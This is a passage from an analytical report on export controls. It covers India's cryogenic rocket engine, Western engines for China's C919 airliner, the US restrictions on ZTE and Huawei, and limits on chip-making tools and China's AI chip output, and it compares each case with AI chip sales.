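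The approach suits engines because a buyer can learn little from a finished one about how to make another. Engineers can measure every part, but they can't tell from the measurements how the maker treated the metal or which errors are harmless.

### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. This combination is very efficient but hard to handle, because hydrogen stays liquid only below −253°C. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted such an engine for the top stage of a new rocket, the GSLV, which would lift 2.5-tonne communications satellites towards geostationary orbit. ISRO's smaller rocket could lift only about one tonne.

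ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop the engine on its own and six with imported technology, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. After talks with the United States, Japan and France failed, ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos in January 1991. India would pay about $128 million for two ready-to-fly rocket stages and the technology to build more.

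The contract conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that the United States and six allies began in 1987. Its guidelines restricted engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) above 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. The Soviet engine produced 73.5 kilonewtons for about 720 seconds, a total impulse almost fifty times the limit. An ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had warned that American sanctions were inevitable and that Moscow would give in, but The Week (2026) reports that nobody at ISRO would listen.

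The United States imposed the sanctions in May 1992. For two years, they barred Glavkosmos and ISRO from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or winning US government contracts. The US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) also said that ending the deal could lead to a waiver. Russia, which had inherited the contract, withdrew from the technology transfer in July 1993. Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian negotiators, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993). He also said that cancelling would eliminate a potential competitor. If the contract was worth only $128 million, Russia gave up less than he suggested.

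Under the revised deal, India received four stages and two mock-ups for the original price, but no technology. It later bought three more stages at $3 million each.

### Copying an engine without the "know-why"

In April 1994, ISRO began a project to reproduce the Russian engine. Its chairman had told The Hindu the previous July that a rocket with an Indian engine would be ready in about four years, but ISRO's engineers privately expected it to take ten. The first flight, in April 2010, was 16 years after the project began, and it failed. ISRO first succeeded in January 2014.

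Indian engineers produced drawings from the documents they had, but these were in Russian and contained ambiguities, and the meetings to resolve them had barely started when Russia ended the transfer. S. Ramakrishnan, who had run the centre that built the engine, said in Frontline's *‘Will be able to repeat the success’* (2014) that it is harder to follow someone else's design without the "know-why". Whenever a part differed slightly from the drawing or a test gave an odd result, his team had to work out for itself whether it mattered. The Russians refused to explain certain critical parts, including the booster pump. In the 2010 flight, the hydrogen booster pump stopped within two seconds, though a Russian explanation might not have prevented this.

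Ramakrishnan believed the Russians kept quiet because they wanted ISRO as a "tied customer" whose orders would help their factories survive. Permission to sell engines thus gave Russia a commercial reason to protect the know-how, a reason it would not have had under a complete ban.

The Indian companies that made the engine also had to learn new manufacturing methods. They took a long time to master vacuum brazing, which joins the parts of the thrust chamber. The main pump was also hard to make, because gas at over 500°C drives a turbine connected to pumps full of extremely cold liquid.

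The Russian stages India bought were heavier and less efficient than promised, so the GSLV carried only 1.5 tonnes on its first flight in 2001. By Frontline's count, six of the seven stages flew, two of those launches succeeded, and the Russian stage caused two of the four failures. Still, preparing the stages for launch taught Indian engineers something about the technology.

### How much of the delay came from the restriction

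ISRO's forecasts of six years with the technology and 15 without it imply that losing it would delay India's own engine by nine years. The 15-year forecast was nearly right for the first flight. The six-year forecast was probably too optimistic, because the Russian engine had never flown and the GSLV was not ready until 2001 even with a finished stage. If a full transfer would have given India a working engine of its own between 2001 and 2005, the restriction delayed it by 9 to 13 years.

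ISRO's own earlier decisions may have delayed an Indian cryogenic engine about as much as the withholding of know-how did. ISRO closed its first cryogenic project in 1974. Around the same time, according to two former ISRO officials cited by Frontline, it turned down French engine technology at a thousandth of the price France asked a decade later. In 1983 an ISRO team delivered a 15-volume plan for an Indian engine, but the agency then spent years deciding whether to import one. If it had started work in 1984 and needed the same 20 years, it would have succeeded in 2004.

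Other estimates of the delay are harder to accept. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that the success should have come two decades earlier, which would have been three years after the contract and sooner than ISRO itself had hoped. At the other extreme, Baskaran's *The impact of export controls on indigenous technology development* (2000) concluded that export controls had caused "only small delays" to India's space programme. But he was judging the whole programme, well before the engine flew. He also argued that controls hurt most when a country is just starting to learn a technology, which fits the cryogenic engine well.

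By 2014 India could put a two-tonne satellite on course for geostationary orbit without Russian help, making it the sixth country to master the technology. It was also developing an engine with more than twice the thrust. That engine first reached orbit in 2017 and launched India's Moon lander in 2023. In the meantime India had paid foreign companies to launch many of its communications satellites. The restriction probably slowed India's missile programme less than its space programme. The Wire Science notes that fuelling a cryogenic engine and preparing the rocket takes days, which makes it a poor choice for a weapon, and that India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel. American officials worried more about the wider knowledge that came with the technology, such as how to join rocket stages.

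### Western engines for China's airliner

The C919 is a single-aisle passenger jet made by the state-owned company COMAC to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It first flew in 2017 and entered service in 2023. Every C919 in commercial service uses the LEAP-1C engine from CFM International, a joint venture of the American company GE and the French company Safran. CFM supplies finished engines and support, but not the know-how to make the engines. COMAC depends on American companies for other parts.

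The United States suspended engine exports to COMAC in late May 2025 in retaliation for China's restrictions on rare earths, ch-aviation reported. The suspension also covered components from Honeywell and RTX and lasted roughly five weeks, according to The Air Current. GE confirmed on 7 July that deliveries had resumed. COMAC had planned to increase production sharply that year but fell short. *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) puts COMAC's order book at more than 1,000 C919s.

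COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). It delivered only 11 of these in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, COMAC would need more than sixty years to fill its orders. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports a 35% fall in the company's deliveries and links it to restricted access to Western engines and electronics, but also notes that COMAC's programmes are still maturing. The delivered aircraft fly regularly, averaging 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for the A320.

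The US government has since added something close to a quota. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had begun limiting how many parts it licensed for the company. Officials wanted to prevent stockpiling, according to 中财网's *美国放缓飞机零部件对华出口 贸易谈判筹码显著加强* (2026). China has asked the US to guarantee supplies of aircraft parts, but American officials are reluctant because they see the parts as leverage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*.

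China's alternative is the CJ-1000A, from the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC). AECC completed the first one in late 2017 and later aimed to certify the model in 2025, according to AirInsight. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that the engine has passed most of its tests and should receive its certificate in 2027 or 2028. After that, COMAC must test it on the C919 and certify the combination. Analysts cited by Kok don't expect mass production until around 2030.

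The CJ-1000A's target is to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but its design gives some reason to doubt that it will. Jet engines save fuel partly by using a large fan to push more air around the core, and AirInsight (2025) judges that the CJ-1000A lags behind the LEAP in this respect. Airlines will learn the real figure only once the engine is in regular service.

### Do continued sales keep a rival dependent?

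Advocates of chip sales to China assume that imports discourage domestic development. In aerospace, the clearest support for this idea comes from India in the 1980s, when ISRO put off a plan for its own engine because it hoped to buy the know-how, which would have made its own research unnecessary. When ISRO was later due to receive seven finished Russian stages instead, it continued to develop a replacement because it knew they would run out. In 1995–96 India allocated almost half of its $330 million space budget to the GSLV, according to FlightGlobal.

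China also developed engines while it could buy foreign ones. AECC built the first CJ-1000A more than seven years before the 2025 suspension. China also developed the WS-10 for its fighter jets, though it had bought Russian engines for them for many years. *China's J-15 naval jet appears with indigenous WS-10 engines* (Kadidal and Narayanan) reported the WS-10 on a naval fighter in 2022. In both India and China, the state paid for the research, so the engine makers could begin without customers.

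The LEAP-1C also let COMAC put the C919 into service before China's own engine, the CJ-1000A, was ready. Without a foreign engine, the C919 would probably not have entered service until around 2030. COMAC has instead certified the aircraft, trained crews and learned from several years of airline service. Foreign engines have therefore increased future demand for the CJ-1000A, which will have a working aircraft and a long list of orders waiting for it.

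A permanent ban in 2025 would have halted C919 production, and AECC would have earned nothing from airliner engines for several years because it had no certified engine to sell. Sales of foreign engines are likely to hurt AECC's CJ-1000A more once it is certified, when buyers could choose the proven LEAP instead. Even then, the government could tell state-owned airlines which engine to take. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, told the South China Morning Post that the aim was to secure supply and give airlines more choice, not to replace every imported engine.

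Chinese airlines still order foreign engines in large numbers. *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that China Eastern chose CFM engines for 101 new Airbus jets in November 2026. The order shows how much China depends on Western engines, but it doesn't show that Chinese airlines would reject a Chinese engine, because Airbus offers only two engines for that aircraft, both Western.

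China's dependence on imported engines gives the United States leverage, which it used in 2025 and again in 2026. Each use gives China another reason to finish the CJ-1000A, even if it is expensive. The 2025 suspension has not visibly sped up the engine's development, and certification is now two or three years behind the earlier target. Money and political support can shorten the remaining testing only to a limited extent.

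### Why engines differ from chips

Certification is the biggest difference between jet engines and AI chips. Regulators require engine makers to show that an engine survives ice, water, bird strikes and high altitude. Changing the engine on an approved airliner also means rechecking the structural loads, the airflow over the wing and the flight controls. To sell widely abroad, COMAC also needs foreign regulators' approval, and *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reports that Europe's regulator had not yet certified even the LEAP-powered C919 in July 2026. No regulator has to approve an AI chip before a data centre installs it. An AI developer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, while an airline can't use an engine that falls slightly short of requirements. A domestic chip can therefore win orders much earlier in its development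 than a domestic engine can.

Engines also stay in service for decades and need parts and overhauls throughout. In May 2026 GE Aerospace announced that a Chengdu workshop, a joint venture with Air China, would become the first in China to service the C919's engines under CFM's programme. Such arrangements keep the airline tied to the manufacturer long after the sale. A chip needs much less from its maker once installed, so the seller has less power over chips already delivered. But chip owners usually replace them within a few years, so they choose a supplier more often.

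Finally, engine makers have few engines to learn from. The 43 delivered C919s carry 86 engines, not counting spares. After the 2010 failure, India waited almost four years to fly its next cryogenic engine, while a chip factory can test a change on many wafers within months. Withholding know-how could therefore delay an engine maker longer than it would delay a chipmaker that already has the machines it needs.

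## Cutting off a company, with exceptions: ZTE and Huawei

The engine restrictions withheld one component that the buyer could not make. With ZTE and Huawei, China's two largest telecom equipment makers, the United States restricted the companies themselves, which depended on many foreign parts. It cut ZTE off almost completely in 2018, then reopened trade after three months in return for ZTE paying money and accepting supervision. From 2019 it cut Huawei off in stages, with exceptions at each stage.

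### ZTE's three months without American parts

In March 2017 ZTE admitted that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea and hidden the evidence. It paid $892 million, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a seven-year ban on exports to the company on condition that it kept to the settlement. ZTE told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, but almost all of them had received their bonuses. According to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE argued that it would never knowingly have risked a penalty that "would effectively destroy the Company". BIS activated the ban in April 2018.

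The ban nearly destroyed ZTE. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, the company announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (*Inside Information Announcement*, 2018). American companies supplied only an estimated 25–30% of the components in its products (Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang, *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front*, 2018), but ZTE could not sell phones without them. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, made most of the chips in ZTE's phones, and Android phones without Google's app store are very hard to sell outside China.

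ZTE's revenue fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2018 to 11.9 billion in the second, according to its *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement*. It recovered to 26.7 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, after trade had resumed. ZTE lost 7.0 billion yuan over the year, much of it because of the American fine, and its research spending fell by 16%.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Superseding Settlement Agreement* of June 2018, ZTE paid $1 billion and left another $400 million with an American bank as security. It also had to replace its entire board and dismiss its senior managers. For ten years it must pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by BIS, who has access to its staff and records. If ZTE breaks the rules during that time, BIS can take the $400 million and restore the ban. The U.S. Department of Commerce lifted the ban in July 2018 (*Commerce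 Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018).

ZTE accepted these terms because the ban was costing it more. Its revenue was about $2.4 billion lower in the second quarter than in the first, and it could not replace the missing parts soon. A government can demand harsh terms for lifting a ban when the buyer has no substitutes, but it loses bargaining power as substitutes appear.

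ZTE paid the $1.4 billion as a lump sum, so unlike an export fee, it did not raise the price of American parts. The suspended ban gave ZTE a stronger reason to look for other suppliers than the payment did.

The settlement did little to hold back ZTE's technology, and was not meant to. BIS had imposed the ban to punish ZTE for false statements, and President Trump pushed for a deal during trade talks with China. The settlement also let American suppliers sell to ZTE again. Shares of Acacia Communications, which made optical parts and earned almost a third of its revenue from ZTE, had fallen 35% when the ban became public.

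ZTE's revenue has since passed its pre-ban level. It reached 116.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2017 (王, 2026, *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元*). Servers and other computing products made up 38% of that revenue, but profit fell by 24%.

### Huawei in 2019: a licence requirement with large gaps

Huawei was much larger than ZTE and less exposed. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors in its best phones, and TSMC manufactured them. Huawei had also had a year to learn from ZTE's experience.

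BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Suppliers now needed licences, which BIS would deny by default. Four days later, BIS issued a 90-day exemption, the *Temporary General License* (2019). It let companies maintain existing Huawei networks, update phones already on sale, share information about security flaws and work with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks. BIS renewed the exemption until August 2020.

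The listing left a larger gap for products made abroad, which generally needed a licence only if controlled American content exceeded a quarter of their value. TSMC could therefore keep making Huawei's Kirin processors, and American companies could supply some goods from foreign factories. Huawei said it bought $18.7 billion of American goods in 2019, up from $11 billion in 2018.

Huawei used the time to stockpile, and its inventories rose from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion a year later. It also redesigned products to remove American parts and declared its phones free of them in 2019, according to Amir (2026) in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*. The claim did not cover the American tools in TSMC's factories.

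The listing did the most damage to Huawei's phone sales abroad, because Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei models. Phones sold in China do not use those apps, and strong sales there more than made up for the loss. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, up from 206 million the year before, according to the market research firm IDC.

### The 2020 rules on foreign-made chips

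In May 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. That covered almost every advanced chip, because all the leading factories use American tools and most designers use American software. According to JD Supra, the rule applied only to products that Huawei had designed or made itself. It stopped TSMC from taking new orders for Huawei's Kirin processors, but Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips.

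BIS closed that gap on 17 August. It also ended the temporary licence, keeping only an exemption for security research on existing networks and equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020). The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that chips already in production could still ship until 14 September. Huawei therefore had four months after the May rule to collect chips already on order, including the Kirin 9000, one of the most advanced phone processors of 2020.

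The stockpile lasted much longer for network equipment than for phones, because Huawei sells relatively few base stations and each can stay in service for years, while its phones needed tens of millions of processors. In November 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, so that Honor could buy chips again.

Huawei's phone shipments fell to about 189 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of its Honor brand, which had shipped roughly 70 million phones a year. Excluding Honor, shipments still fell by about four-fifths between 2019 and 2021. Revenue from consumer products halved in 2021. Huawei reported a record profit that year, but only because it had sold Honor and a server business.

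### Licences for older products

The August 2020 rule included a new exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would decide case by case on foreign-made items that could support telecom equipment only below the 5G level, and would presume denial for the rest.

Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents released by Congress and reported by Deccan Herald. The $61 billion was more than three times what Huawei said it had spent on American goods in 2019, but it overstates what Huawei received in those months, because a licence permits sales up to a limit and usually lasts several years. BIS also reportedly allowed chips for video screens and other equipment in cars, according to a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) that called for much stronger controls.

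Qualcomm could sell 4G phone chips to Huawei, and Intel could sell it some laptop and server processors. Huawei bought more than 40 million chipsets from Qualcomm in 2023, according to Fierce Network's *Intel and Qualcomm hit by latest mobile Huawei export ban*.

Huawei's flagship phones in 2021 and 2022 used versions of Qualcomm's best processors that could connect only to 4G networks. In effect, the rule set a performance threshold for the radio but not for computing power. Huawei's customers lost faster downloads but got processors well beyond what any Chinese factory could make.

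The US government withdrew Qualcomm's and Intel's licences to sell to Huawei in May 2024, soon after Huawei released a laptop with a new Intel processor. It revoked eight licences in the first half of the year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024). Qualcomm had already said it expected its sales to Huawei to end that year. Huawei had its own phone processors again by then, so the withdrawal hurt its laptop business more than its phone business. In 2025 Huawei released laptops with its own processor and operating system.

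### Huawei's return to advanced phone chips

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023 with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, made the processor with a "7-nanometre" process. The number no longer refers to the size of any part of a chip, but a smaller number means a later generation that fits more transistors into the same area.

TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. A few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro came out, Apple released a phone with a 3-nanometre processor from TSMC, two generations ahead. The Kirin 9000S was also a generation behind the 5-nanometre Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. The launch of the 9000S showed that SMIC could supply a large phone maker without EUV machines.

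The gap has narrowed on some measures. The Kirin 9030, which Huawei introduced in late 2025, uses a newer SMIC process. The process's closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer together than in Intel's newest process, 18A, but its transistor density is 38% lower, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38% on density* (James, 2026). The processor also remains significantly less energy-efficient than its global competitors, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026). An inefficient processor drains a phone's battery faster and has to slow down when it gets hot.

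Huawei is now trying to improve chip performance without shrinking transistors. On 1 October 2026 it launched the Mate 90 series, whose most expensive standard model uses the Kirin 9050 Pro processor. This chip uses what Huawei calls "logic folding" to shorten the distance that signals travel (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Bùi calls the results impressive in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The cheaper Mate 90 models use the Kirin 9030 and 9035, possibly because the 9050 Pro is expensive or hard to make in large numbers.

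### Revenue, research and market share

Huawei's total revenue has almost returned to its 2020 peak:

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research and development (billion yuan) | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 16% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 21% |
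| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | 467.8 | 121.4 | 26% |

The 2025 figures come from Huawei (2026) and the 2026 figures from Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). Revenue growth slowed to 2.2% in 2025, partly because cloud computing revenue fell, according to Zhang's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain 'Steady'* (2026).

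Huawei has regained its old level of revenue but has not made up the growth it lost. Its revenue grew by 19% in 2019. At only 5% a year after that, it would have reached about 1,150 billion yuan in 2025, but actual revenue was 23% lower. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, because the world phone market had stopped growing.

Huawei's research spending rose every year, even when its revenue fell sharply. But it grew by about 6.5% a year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 20% a year in the three years before. The restrictions may have changed what Huawei researched, but there is no sign in the totals that they made it spend more before 2026. In the first half of that year, research spending rose by 25%. Net profit fell by 36% because of the extra research and sharply higher input costs, according to Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026).

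Huawei's phone business has recovered mainly in China and has regained little of its former position elsewhere. It shipped about 47 million phones in China in 2025 and narrowly led the market, by IDC's count. Its shipments there grew again in the third quarter of 2026 while the overall Chinese market shrank by 15.4%, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

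The restrictions hardly hurt Huawei's network equipment business. The market research firm Dell'Oro put Huawei's share of world telecom equipment revenue at 28% in 2019 and 31% in both 2020 and 2024. Heavy 5G spending by Chinese operators helped make up for contracts Huawei lost elsewhere.

Huawei lost some of those contracts because governments restricted what it could sell. Australia barred it from 5G networks in 2018, and in July 2020 Britain told operators to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Unlike the quotas on memory chips and rockets, these bans created no scarcity rent for Huawei, because they left it no 5G sales in those markets on which to charge a higher price. US export controls also contributed to the British decision, because British officials concluded that the chip rules would force Huawei to use unfamiliar parts whose security they could not vouch for.

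### Lost years, or the start of a Chinese supply chain?

On one reading, the restrictions worked. Huawei went from one of the world's two largest phone makers to selling mostly in one country. It went almost three years without a new high-end processor of its own, then returned with one made on an older process. This is good evidence that the restrictions harmed Huawei's frontier capability, because the losses came soon after the 2020 rules and were greatest in the business that used the most chips.

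Another reading is that the United States turned Huawei from TSMC's customer into the organiser of a Chinese chip industry. While Huawei could buy from TSMC, it had little reason to help SMIC make advanced processors. Once it lost access to TSMC, it had no alternative. SMIC gained a customer with first-rate chip designers, a large market for expensive phones and a willingness to accept worse chips. Huawei's investment company, Hubble, also bought stakes in dozens of Chinese makers of chips, materials, tools and design software. In the statistical studies, suppliers of listed firms gained too.

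Huawei set up Hubble in April 2019, a month before its listing, so it had begun preparing before it lost access. China's government was also already financing SMIC. Huawei might have made part of the move to Chinese suppliers anyway, but the restrictions probably hastened it by several years and made it far larger.

The two readings are compatible because Huawei's phones got worse before its suppliers improved. How far that improvement can spread from phones to AI depends largely on how many advanced chips SMIC can make.

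The exceptions made the cut-off less damaging to Huawei. Gaps in the 2019 restrictions and the four-month delay in 2020 let it build up stocks, which kept its network business supplied and postponed the collapse in its phone sales. Qualcomm's 4G chips then kept Huawei's phones on sale. Without those chips, Huawei would have had fewer shops, software developers and loyal customers when its Kirin processors returned.

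There is little sign that the exceptions discouraged substitution. Huawei invested in Chinese suppliers the whole time it could buy from Qualcomm, because it wanted 5G and had good reason to expect the licences to end. Qualcomm's sales also took little business from SMIC, which could not have made comparable processors in quantity. By April 2021, BIS had separately approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's own suppliers, and some of the goods they covered may have helped SMIC prepare for Huawei's orders.

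The phone-chip licences therefore brought Qualcomm income but did not keep Huawei dependent on its chips. They also gave the US government less leverage because it withdrew them about eight months after Huawei had returned with its own processor. Refusing the licences in 2021 would have hurt Huawei much more, because it then had almost no alternative to those chips.

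## Limits on chip-making tools, and the ceiling on China's own output

When Huawei returned to advanced phone processors in 2023, it was still unclear how many AI chips SMIC could make for it. The effect of a restriction on imported AI chips depends largely on that number. In the invented market described earlier, a ban was the cheapest way to withhold a chip only while domestic producers could not expand. Chinese chipmakers have customers and state money, so they are limited mainly by a lack of tools and of the skill to get the most from them. Many of the best tools come from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, whose governments all restrict sales to China.

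### Which tools China can buy

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit on a wafer, and a shorter wavelength can print a finer pattern. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and China has never been able to buy them. They use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have used EUV since at least the 5-nanometre generation.

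The rules on DUV machines depend on how well the machine performs and who is buying it. The most capable DUV machines are immersion scanners, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export scanners that can align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. That October the United States also restricted two slightly less precise models, but only for factories that make advanced chips. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those models in 2024.

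For many other tools, the restrictions depend mainly on who the customer is. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that make processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips beyond certain limits. A factory that makes simpler chips for cars can still buy many of the same machines.

Congress is considering a much stricter law, the MATCH Act. It would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing those already there, according to *Lithography War* by the pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* reports that allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S.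 push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and the EU's trade commissioner also objected.

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Its chief financial officer said the law would speed up the development of Chinese competitors (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but the experience of other Chinese toolmakers gives the argument some support.

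### Finer chips from older machines

The best DUV scanners can print parallel lines no closer than about 76 nanometres apart in a single exposure. SMIC's newest process, N+3, needs some lines to be 32 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and worked out how SMIC probably does this for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. The scanner prints lines 128 nanometres apart. SMIC coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, leaving the film as two thinner lines. Repeating the process gives four lines, 32 nanometres apart.

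With this method and other design changes, N+3 fits about as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for several layers. It is still well short of commercial 5-nanometre processes, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*.

The extra steps make each wafer more expensive. They take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed set of tools finishes fewer wafers, and each step can add defects. In the wiring layers, yield (the share of chips that work) can collapse once alignment errors exceed what the design tolerates, according to Tom's Hardware.

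Low yield hurts AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI, a research group, takes as an example a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, the yield would be 35% for a piece of silicon, or die, of 400 square millimetres, and 18% for one of 665.

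Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in Huawei's recent AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. By the formula, SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies from a wafer at the smaller size. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire pointed out in December 2025 that, on Huawei's own published plans, the new chip has less processing power than the old one. The gain in working dies probably helps to explain why.

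SMIC does not publish its yields. Morgan Stanley expected a yield of 30% on AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on a snippet of the bank's report posted online. Chipmakers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so a reported yield may include chips with some defects. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

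### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026, about four times as many.

The gap in total performance is far larger. Epoch compares chips by dividing their arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950 has about half the speed of an H100. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share reaches only 6%.

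The real gap is probably wider in most uses, because Nvidia's software gets more work out of its chips. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. But the version of the Ascend 950 with the fastest memory roughly matches an H100 on AI work that depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate.

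Other Chinese companies add a little more. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, although Tom's Hardware notes that this depends on getting enough capacity from SMIC and enough memory. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its own chips, according to CSIS. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestically produced AI compute. If that is right, all Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

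Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 from Huawei alone, according to The Decoder. For 2026, McGuire used one million Huawei chips as a central case and two million as a deliberately high one.

The forecasts differ partly because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to distribute 1.6 million dies in 2026, a number close to Epoch's figure. Those dies would make only about 700,000 finished chips, including 100,000 of a planned new chip, because the 910C contains two dies and the new chip four. Forecasters also disagree about how much of Huawei's output comes from SMIC, because Huawei obtained almost three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 by evading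 US controls. A count of chips made entirely in China would exclude those dies.

Whichever estimate is right, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia in 2026. McGuire calculates that even two million chips would give Huawei only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power that year.

### The shortage of fast memory

Epoch based its estimate on where Huawei could get memory for each chip. The last column is a rough conversion from Epoch's performance figures.

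| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

By this estimate, foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Chinese HBM accounts for about 14%, and even that may be an overestimate. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had reportedly delayed its third generation of HBM to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.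 Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

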